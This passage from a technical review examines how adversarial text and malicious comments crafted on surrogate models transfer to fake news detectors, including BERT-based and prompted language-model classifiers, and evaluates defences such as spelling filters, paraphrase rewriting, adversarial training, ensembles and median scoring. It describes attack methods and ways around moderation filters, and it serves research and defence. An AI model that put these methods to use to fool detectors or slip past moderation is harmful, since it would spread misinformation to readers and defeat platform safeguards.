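A surrogate and a target can also share a pretrained component, such as BERT or the GloVe word vectors, even when they have no labelled articles in common. In *To Transfer or Not to Transfer*, Pal and Tople (2020) tested how much this helps an attacker on tasks including fake news detection.

The attacker in this setup knew which type of public model the detector was built on and had a full copy of it. The attacker did not have the detector's training data, its parameters or the design of its remaining layers, but could send it a limited number of queries and see the probabilities it returned. The attacker sent all the queries before altering any articles, but this still does not count as a no-query attack.

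For the detector based on GloVe, the attacker submitted 1,000 single words and recorded how strongly each one pushed the output towards "real" or "fake". "Obama" scored high for real news and "Wikileaks" for fake news. A small model estimated the scores of the remaining 42,000 or so words from their GloVe vectors. To alter an article, the attacker replaced up to 20% of its words with words that had similar vectors but scores favouring the other label. This changed the detector's label to "fake" for 89% of real articles and to "real" for 71% of fake ones, an average of 80%.

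The shared vectors helped the attacker estimate word scores. When the detector used the public GloVe vectors unchanged, the estimates were right for 89% of the words. When the detector's makers had fine-tuned the vectors by training them further on the fake news data, accuracy fell to 62%. Accuracy was 53%, little better than guessing, for a detector that started from random vectors.

However, better estimates did not make the attack more successful. Under the same limits, it succeeded on average 65% of the time against the detector with unchanged vectors and 80% of the time against the fine-tuned one, probably because the fine-tuned detector behaved more like a simple word counter. Classifying articles by the sum of their words' scores was 97% accurate with scores from the fine-tuned detector and 86% accurate with scores from the other. The attack seems to have depended more on correlations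 between words and labels in the detector's training data than on the shared vectors.

Word swaps did not work on the BERT-based detector, so Pal and Tople tried two other changes, the first of which was shortening real articles. In the training set, 72% of real articles but only 45% of fake ones reached BERT's maximum input length, and the detector had learned to treat short articles as fake. Shortening real articles lowered its accuracy on them from about 90% to 12%. The link between length and label is a quirk of this dataset, and a surrogate trained on the same articles would probably learn it too.

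Pal and Tople also added sentences from a real article to 100 short fake ones. This moved the fake articles closer to the real one in the public BERT model's representation, and the detector's accuracy on them fell from 100% to 61%. They attribute the drop to the shared model. But the added sentences also made the articles longer, and the detector associated length with real news, so it is unclear how much the shared model contributed.

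Pal and Tople conclude that building on a public model makes text classifiers easier to attack, but they did not test this directly by running the same attack on detectors trained from scratch. *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025) examined whether training BERT on one task first makes it easier to attack on another. For one attack method, the change in success rate relative to ordinary training ranged from −25% to +30% depending on the pair of tasks, and the average change was close to zero.

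### Detectors built on large language models

A large language model can classify news from a written instruction, without training on labelled articles. A detector built this way shares no labelled training set with a surrogate, although the model's pretraining data may have included public datasets or fact-checkers' verdicts. If the detector's makers fine-tune the model on labelled news, an attacker with the same data is closer to the situation in MALCOM.

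Most recent attacks on such detectors don't use a surrogate trained on shared data. *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026) uses language models to change the emotional tone of news items. Tong and colleagues also tested their malicious comments on prompted language models. On one Chinese dataset, the F1 score of the open model Qwen2.5-32B fell from 0.831 to 0.282. The much older dEFEND had a smaller drop on both of the Chinese datasets mentioned earlier. A Qwen model of the same size also wrote some of the comments, which may have made them more effective against Qwen.

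Sultana and colleagues tested transfer with rewritten statements from the LIAR dataset. All of the statements that had fooled Llama-3-70B also fooled a separate classifier, as did 72% of those that had fooled GPT-4o. Only 65% of the statements had fooled GPT-4o, so about 47% of the original set fooled both GPT-4o and the classifier. An older kind of attack, based on typos, synonyms and simple paraphrases, succeeded 0% of the time on Llama and 1% of the time on GPT-4o.

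The 100% success rate against Llama may be partly due to lenient checking, since Llama itself checked whether each rewritten statement kept its meaning. When GPT-4o did both the rewriting and the checking, the rate was 61%. Sultana and colleagues also found that the attacking model sometimes inserted fictional scenarios into the fake news statements, which can change their claims.

*Text Adversarial Attacks with Dynamic Outputs* trains a surrogate on the target's outputs for 50 texts. With one further query per text, the attack succeeded more than 40% of the time against several language models, including some GPT models. As with He and colleagues' copied classifier, the surrogate learns from the target's outputs instead of shared labels.

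### A comparison from network security

The closest controlled comparison of language models with conventional targets comes from research on detecting attacks on computer networks. In *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers*, Li (2026) trained a surrogate on public traffic data and used it to alter records of network connections without querying the targets. The surrogate was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees. The targets were seven language models, which received each record as text, and two conventional classifiers: LightGBM, which also combines decision trees, and a small neural network.

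The table gives the share of correctly classified records that each kind of target misclassified after the change. Li left out language models that performed poorly on the unaltered records.

| Dataset | Language models, average | LightGBM | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSL-KDD | 28.6% | 32.0% | 0.9% |
| UNSW-NB15 | 29.3% | 32.7% | 6.4% |
| CIC-IDS-2018 | 69.1% | 47.8% | 22.2% |
| RT-IoT2022 | 54.0% | 7.5% | 1.4% |
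| HIKARI-2021 | 30.8% | 44.1% | 3.9% |

Language models were far easier to fool than LightGBM on one dataset, somewhat easier on another, about as easy on two and harder on the last. They were easier to fool than the neural network on all five. The scoring may explain part of this, because Li counted any answer outside the permitted labels as a misclassification.

How often a target gave the same label as the surrogate on unaltered records poorly predicted how well the attack transferred. The neural network agreed with the surrogate at least 72% of the time and the language models only 25 to 68% of the time, yet the attack fooled the language models far more often.

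Changes that altered many features together transferred to language models much better than changes that picked the single most effective feature at each step, with success rates of 54% and 0.5% on RT-IoT2022. The one exception among all the targets was LightGBM on CIC-IDS-2018, whose predictions matched the surrogate's on 98% of records. Very specific changes may transfer well only when the two models are nearly identical.

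Li's results also allow a rough check on whether sharing training data made language models easier to fool. Two of the models, both versions of Qwen3, were fine-tuned on the datasets, and Li lists four others as not fine-tuned. On the four datasets with results for both groups, the average success rates were 31%, 76%, 53% and 29% for the fine-tuned models, and 27%, 62%, 53% and 30% for the others, so there is no consistent effect. The groups also differ in model family and size, and one model in the second group, Llama 3, may have been fine-tuned after all. It had an F1 score of 0.99 on HIKARI-2021, and Li explains one of its results by saying it is expected for models trained on a particular prompt format.

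Much of the damage did not depend on the surrogate. In a separate check on RT-IoT2022, surrogate-guided changes fooled Llama 3 in 61% of cases, while random changes to the same features fooled it in 45%. On HIKARI-2021 the rates were 13% and 9%, well below the 46% that Li reports for the same model in the main test. When Li presented the same records in JSON, a structured data format, guided changes did no better than random ones on RT-IoT2022 and worse on HIKARI-2021.

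These records consist mostly of numbers, so the rates are weak evidence of how often altered news articles would transfer. The random changes are still a useful control for fake news tests, because a prompted detector might also change its answer after an arbitrary rewording. The prompt format also matters, and even attackers with the right training data and language model may not know how the platform presents an article and its comments to the model.

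## Defences and what they do to transfer

A platform can remove malicious comments before they reach the detector, or change the detector so that they have less effect. Removing some comments does not change how well the rest transfer. Changing the detector can make it respond differently from the attacker's surrogate, but few studies test this. Most attack the defended model directly or use text that wasn't designed to fool a model.

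### Filtering by spelling and topic

Le and colleagues put a filter in front of their trained detectors. ScRNN, a program that recognises misspelled words, counted the suspicious words in each comment. The filter removed any comment with more than one suspicious word, and any comment whose topic score was more than 0.05 below that of the article's title.

HotFlip and TextBugger lost about 66% and 68% of their success, while MALCOM lost the least. Without its style part, MALCOM's success rate fell from nearly 100% to a figure printed as "0.64%", which probably means 64%, since the paper gives its other success rates as fractions.

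The paper doesn't say whether these attacks were on the surrogate or on unseen detectors, so the test can't show how filtering affects transferred text. The paper also seems to count every removed comment as a failed attack. Once the malicious comment is removed, the detector should return to its original verdict on the article, which was already the label the attacker wanted for about half of the articles. But a loss of 66% puts HotFlip's success rate well below half.

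The losses may come more from the starting comments than from the misspellings the attacks add. HotFlip and TextBugger each change one word, and the filter tolerates one suspicious word. But both start from CopyCat's comments, and ScRNN removed about a third of those even when they were unedited. The edited comments also had the lowest topic scores of all the attacks on GossipCop, about 0.56 compared with 0.73 for MALCOM. An attacker who started from a tidier and more relevant comment would probably lose less.

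CopyCat's comments are real ones, so when the filter removes a third of them, it is discarding real comments. Le and colleagues don't report how accurate the detectors are on the comments that remain. MALCOM's comments passed the spelling check more often than the real ones did, so the check would increase the share of malicious comments in a discussion that contains both.

*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (Chai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the same limits for such filters in general. Spelling correction works well against altered characters and catches some rare synonyms, but it does little against common synonyms or rewritten sentences. Attackers can also avoid whatever pattern it looks for.

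### Spotting machine-written comments

Le and colleagues also tested whether people could recognise MALCOM's comments, using more than 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and comments for 187 PHEME test items. People who saw a single comment correctly identified whether a machine or a human wrote it 61% of the time for MALCOM's comments and 58% of the time for human ones. When people saw one of each, they picked out the machine's comment 54% of the time.

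None of these results differed significantly from guessing. But the 61% comes from only 46 responses and has a margin of error of about 14 points. The study could easily have missed a modest ability.

Le and colleagues estimate that MALCOM would still succeed more than 80% of the time if moderators removed 60% of its comments. They assume that the attacker starts with one malicious comment for every existing one, so two would remain for every five existing comments. The 80% comes from white-box tests on GossipCop. The estimate also leaves out the genuine comments that moderators would remove by mistake. At the accuracies in the study, they would remove 42% of these, which would leave two malicious comments for every three genuine ones.

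People don't seem to have become better at recognising machine-written text since 2020. *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026) cites several studies in which people recognised it 50 to 55% of the time. *When Detection Fails* (Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko, 2025) tested 250 people on social media posts. They were right 61.2% of the time when OpenAI's GPT-4o had written the machine posts, and 53.9% when a version fine-tuned on 2,000 real tweets had written them.

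Le and colleagues trained a random forest on 91 measures of word use to distinguish MALCOM's comments from human ones, and it was 68% accurate. They estimate that using it as a filter would remove about 70% of MALCOM's comments and 30% of the human ones. If one comment in 100 on a platform is malicious, the filter would delete about 42 genuine comments for each malicious one.

Koren and colleagues state in passing that synthetic comments "can be identified with 99% accuracy". They describe no method, so the figure is hard to compare with the 68%. Both figures could be right, because accuracy depends heavily on what the defender knows about the generator. Dawkins and colleagues trained and tested a RoBERTa classifier on posts from the same model. It was 99.9% accurate for GPT-4o but 71.6% accurate for the fine-tuned version. Classifiers trained on posts from ordinary models scored only 50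 to 56% on posts from fine-tuned ones. Ready-made detection tools were also close to chance on posts from the fine-tuned GPT-4o.

Defenders therefore have a transfer problem too, because their classifier works best on text from a generator it has learned from. Attackers can keep their generator private, and fine-tuning one cost Dawkins and colleagues between 3 cents and $26. MALCOM's generator also learned from real comments, so a defender without samples of its output might do much worse than 99%.

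Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would miss real comments copied from other articles, because people wrote them. The spelling filter would stop some, but the attacker can choose comments that pass it. A platform could check whether a comment has already appeared under another article. An attacker could get around a search for exact copies by rewording the comments with a language model, but the detector might then catch them as machine-written. *Adversarial Analysis of Fake News Detectors* mentions plans for a filter based on the properties that make real comments effective in attacks, but gives no results.

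### Rewriting text before classifying it

A platform can also rewrite suspicious text instead of deleting it. *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite* (2023) trained a program called ATINTER to remove adversarial edits from film review sentences, using edits aimed at a BERT classifier. Without further training, ATINTER raised the accuracy of three other classifiers under attack by 16.6% on average, and lowered their accuracy on unaltered text by less than 1%. The paper suggests that attacks on the same dataset often make similar changes, which would mean that shared data can help defenders as well as attackers.

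Chai and colleagues combine rewriting with several detectors and adversarial training, and test the result on rumours, hate speech and extremist posts. A language model writes $N$ paraphrases of each post, the detectors score the original and all the paraphrases, and the system averages the scores. For a single detector with equal weights, they derive this lower bound on the probability of a correct verdict:

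$$1-\frac{\sigma^2}{(N+1)\,\delta^2}$$

Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the detector's score across texts with the same meaning, and $\delta$ is the distance of the average score from the decision threshold. More paraphrases raise the bound, but it holds only if the average score is on the correct side of the threshold and the errors on different paraphrases are uncorrelated. A detector is likely to make similar errors on similar sentences, so the benefit of adding paraphrases is probably smaller than the bound implies.

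They report better accuracy under attack, but their reasoning doesn't apply to malicious comments. It assumes that every adversarial text is a reworded version of an original that has the same meaning and that the detector classified correctly, whereas a malicious comment has no such original. A paraphrase may remove the one odd word that makes a comment work, but if the comment works by claiming that a newspaper has confirmed the story, every good paraphrase will keep that claim.

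### Adversarial training

In a simple form, adversarial training for a detector that reads comments minimises the loss on each article with and without malicious comments:

$$\min_{\theta_T}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\ell\big(y_i,\,f_T(x_i,C_i)\big)+\ell\big(y_i,\,f_T(x_i,\,C_i\oplus C_i^{adv})\big)\Big]$$

where $\theta_T$ stands for the target's parameters. The label $y_i$ stays the same in both terms, so the detector learns to give the right answer despite the added comments.

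*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), the paper that introduced TextFooler, ran an early test of adversarial training on film reviews and sentence pairs. It retrained BERT on the original training data plus texts that had fooled it, then attacked it again. The retrained model was harder to fool, but the new attack was built against that model, so the experiment didn't test transfer. Le and colleagues left adversarial training against MALCOM to future work.

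CogniDir, Tong and colleagues' system, uses adversarial training against three types of malicious comments: fact distortion, which adds invented details such as case numbers; logical confusion, which draws a false conclusion from true facts; and emotional manipulation, which uses fear or conspiracy stories. Three language models wrote the comments for both training and testing.

After each pass through the training data, CogniDir measures how well the detector copes with each type $j$. It takes the detector's accuracy $a_j$ and its typical confidence in the correct label $q_j$, and computes a vulnerability score and a share of the next round's comments:

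$$s_j=-a_j\ln q_j-(1-a_j)\ln(1-q_j),\qquad p_j=\frac{s_j+1}{\sum_k (s_k+1)}$$

A type that often fools the detector gets a higher score and so a larger share. Tong and colleagues tested this on two Chinese datasets, Weibo16 and Weibo20, and on the English RumourEval-19. The table gives F1 scores before the attack, under attack, and under attack after adversarial training, in that order.

| Dataset | dEFEND | GenFEND | CogniDir |
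|---|---|---|---|
| Weibo16 | 0.902 / 0.727 / 0.745 | 0.915 / 0.578 / 0.867 | 0.955 / 0.792 / 0.945 |
| Weibo20 | 0.884 / 0.557 / 0.585 | 0.892 / 0.640 / 0.761 | 0.936 / 0.728 / 0.947 |
| RumourEval-19 | 0.648 / 0.407 / 0.687 | 0.662 / 0.456 / 0.606 | 0.822 / 0.552 / 0.812 |

CogniDir recovered almost everything it had lost, and training cut the attacks' average success rate by 45%, to 11.6%. The RumourEval-19 test set has only 55 items, so those scores are imprecise.

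It's less clear that the changing shares are responsible. Early in training, accuracy was 0.82 on fact distortion, 0.69 on logical confusion and 0.59 on emotional manipulation. If the detector's confidence roughly matched its accuracy, the formula would give shares of 31%, 34% and 35%. Each article gets six comments, so these shares round to two of each type, the same as without any adjustment. Yet replacing the scores with random numbers lowered F1 by about 16 points on average, a large difference that the published formula doesn't explain.

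The detectors may also have learned to recognise the attack comments. A malicious comment argues against the true label, so a detector that can tell which comments are malicious could predict the opposite of what they argue. Tong and colleagues saw signs of this shortcut when they used a single language model to write all the comments. On RumourEval-19, the trained detector then scored 0.924 under attack, compared with 0.822 without any attack. They used three language models in the main experiment to reduce this effect, but dEFEND still did better under attack than before it on RumourEval-19, so some of the shortcut may remain. An attacker with a different language model might get around the defence, and Tong and colleagues say they did not test unseen models exhaustively.

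None of these tests used a surrogate, so they don't show whether CogniDir would resist comments optimised against a similar detector. *Iron Sharpens Iron* comes closer to testing this. It trains detectors of machine-written text against its own surrogate-guided attack, but that attack also queries the target.

### When the attacker's surrogate has the same defence

An attacker with the target's training data can apply adversarial training to the surrogate as well. *Defense That Attacks* tested how this affects transfer, using 2,000 photographs, eight surrogates and sixteen targets. Half of the surrogates and half of the targets had gone through adversarial training. The table shows the targets' average accuracy on the attacked photographs, so lower numbers mean better transfer.

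| Surrogate | Ordinary target | Adversarially trained target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Targets with adversarial training did 15 points better than those without it against ordinary surrogates, but 13 points worse against adversarially trained surrogates. A defence that looks good in a test with ordinary surrogates could therefore fail against an attacker who also uses adversarial training.

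However, the adversarially trained models had trained on changes of only up to 2 brightness levels out of 255, while the attack used changes of up to 16. These models were also only 50% to 72% accurate on unaltered photographs, which may explain part of the 13-point gap.

It is unknown whether this happens with text, but it could if adversarial training teaches detectors to ignore accidental word patterns and rely more on what comments claim. Two such detectors would have more in common, so a comment with a persuasive false claim might fool both. Adversarial training can also backfire on unfamiliar data, as Richards and colleagues found with images.

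### Private training data

Le and colleagues' advice to build private training sets has a price, which they acknowledge: the platform has fewer labelled examples to learn from.

The evidence that keeping training data private would reduce transfer is mixed. Less overlap clearly weakened the attack on only two of the four image datasets that Richards and colleagues tested, and Song and colleagues' trigger phrases kept roughly half of their effect across different film reviews. Private data seems likely to help somewhat, but a platform shouldn't expect it to stop the attack.

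How well private training data protects a detector should depend on where the data comes from. Private articles from the same publishers as the public data, labelled by the same fact-checkers, would probably contain many of the same word–label correlations. Private data also gives little protection if the attacker can query the detector and train a surrogate on its outputs.

The smaller training set could cancel the benefit, since less accurate detectors were easier to fool in Koren and colleagues' tests. Adding private data to the public data may therefore be better than replacing the public data. In the invented example with "insider" and "official", mixing in articles without the pattern was enough to protect the articles that the detector had scored well above the threshold.

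Training on private comments may defend against malicious comments better than training on private articles, and it is much cheaper. Because the labels belong to the articles, a platform can combine public verdicts with comments that only it holds, without paying for more fact-checking. Both MALCOM and CopyCat take their wording from the comments in the shared training set. Le and colleagues did not test training the target on different comments about the same articles, though this would be easy to do.

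### Removing word–label correlations

A developer can also keep the public data and remove the patterns that an attacker would exploit. *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals* (2020) does this by adding altered copies of the training texts. If a negative review calls a free book boring, "boring" is the reason for the label and "free" is incidental. A copy that changes "boring" and reverses the label still contains "free", which now occurs with both labels. Training on both versions raised accuracy on altered test texts by 12 to 25 percentage points.

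The same method would work for "insider" in corpus A, where the word occurs in 30 fake items and 10 real ones. If every item got a copy that kept the word but had the opposite label, "insider" would occur in 40 of 200 fake items and 40 of 200 real ones. Its weight would then be zero, so an attacker would gain nothing by swapping it.

Such copies are hard to make for news. Changing one word can turn a bad review into a good one, but turning a false story into a true one requires knowing what happened. A program that only reads the text can't do that reliably.

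Other methods don't need altered copies. Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, found that accidental correlations cause a model to place unrelated words close together in its internal representation. They add a term to the training loss that prevents this, and report significantly better robustness without extra data. *Out-of-distribution Evidence-aware Fake News Detection via Dual Adversarial Debiasing* (2023) covers detectors that compare a news item with evidence. It trains additional networks to guess the label from the news item alone or the evidence alone, and trains the detector so that these guesses fail. The detector must then rely mainly on comparing the two.

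These methods are designed for unfamiliar data, and there is no sign that anyone has tested them on text from a surrogate. They should reduce transfer if the attacker's surrogate still relies on patterns that the target has unlearned. An attacker could avoid this by cleaning the surrogate's data in the same way. Cleaning may also lower a detector's score on its own dataset. For example, a GossipCop detector that could no longer recognise E! Online's style would probably do worse on GossipCop, even if it judged other news better.

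Yuan and colleagues suggest using their word-replacement rules to find a model's weak points. The version based on word counts needs only the training set, so a developer can use it to find the words an attacker would try first.

### Combining several detectors

Text that fools one detector may not fool a group of them. *Adversarial Attacks and Dimensionality in Text Classifiers* (2024) built attacks against models with word vectors of various dimensions, then tested them on models with the same or different dimensions. The attacks' success depended strongly on dimension. On a Twitter dataset, groups of models resisted the attacks much better than a single model did. Of the defences covered here, this one came closest to being tested on text built against another model, though the test didn't involve fake news.

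The gradient calculation from the previous section suggests why the choice of detectors matters more than their number. There, each model's gradient was the sum of a part $c$ that all the models share and a quirk $q_i$ of its own, at right angles to everything else. Suppose the target averages $n$ detectors trained on the same data, and the attacker has one surrogate. For a small change of length $\varepsilon$, the target's loss rises by about

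$$\varepsilon\,\frac{g_S\cdot g_T}{\lVert g_S\rVert}=\varepsilon\,\frac{\lVert c\rVert^2}{\sqrt{\lVert c\rVert^2+\lVert q\rVert^2}}.$$

This value does not depend on the number of detectors $n$. Averaging cancels the target's quirks, which helps against a white-box attacker, but a transferred attack doesn't rely on those quirks. If only $k$ of the $n$ detectors share $c$ with the surrogate and the rest have learned unrelated patterns, the effect shrinks to $k/n$ of this value. Adding more detectors trained on the same data would therefore not reduce transfer, while training half of them on data with different patterns would halve the effect.

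Real detectors won't follow this exactly, because word edits are not small changes and a group of detectors may vote instead of averaging. Using different tokenizers should also help, since the same edit can look very different to a word-based and a character-based detector. But attackers can combine models too, and attacks built on Yuan and colleagues' mixed groups of surrogates fooled many designs at once. A group of fake news detectors that differ in both training data and tokenizer still needs testing against such an attack.

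### Limiting the effect of a few comments

Some detectors, including the convolutional network and TextCNN in MALCOM's tests, average over the comments. A small share of extreme values can change an average greatly.

A median is harder to move than a mean. Suppose a detector scores each comment, with positive scores meaning "fake". Five genuine comments score +1 each, and an attacker adds two that score −4 each. The mean falls from +1 to −0.43, which changes the verdict, while the median stays at +1. To move the median, the attacker would need at least as many malicious comments as genuine ones.

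This doesn't help when the malicious comment is the only one, which was the case in all of MALCOM's main transfer tests. A detector could instead give comments less weight until there are more of them, for example by computing

$$\text{score}=s_{\text{article}}+\frac{n}{n+5}\,s_{\text{comments}},$$

where $n$ is now the number of comments. A single comment would get a sixth of the full weight, and 20 comments would get 80%. The detector would then learn less from comments in the first minutes after publication, when stopping a false story matters most. The text-only CSI couldn't use this rule at all, because it doesn't read the article.

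A platform could also use Koren and colleagues' influence measure as a defence. It would recompute the verdict leaving out one comment at a time, and send the article to a human reviewer if removing any single comment changed the verdict. An attacker could respond by posting several comments that each have a small effect, so the platform would have to leave out groups of comments as well. Neither this check nor the two scoring rules appears to have been tested against malicious comments built using a surrogate.
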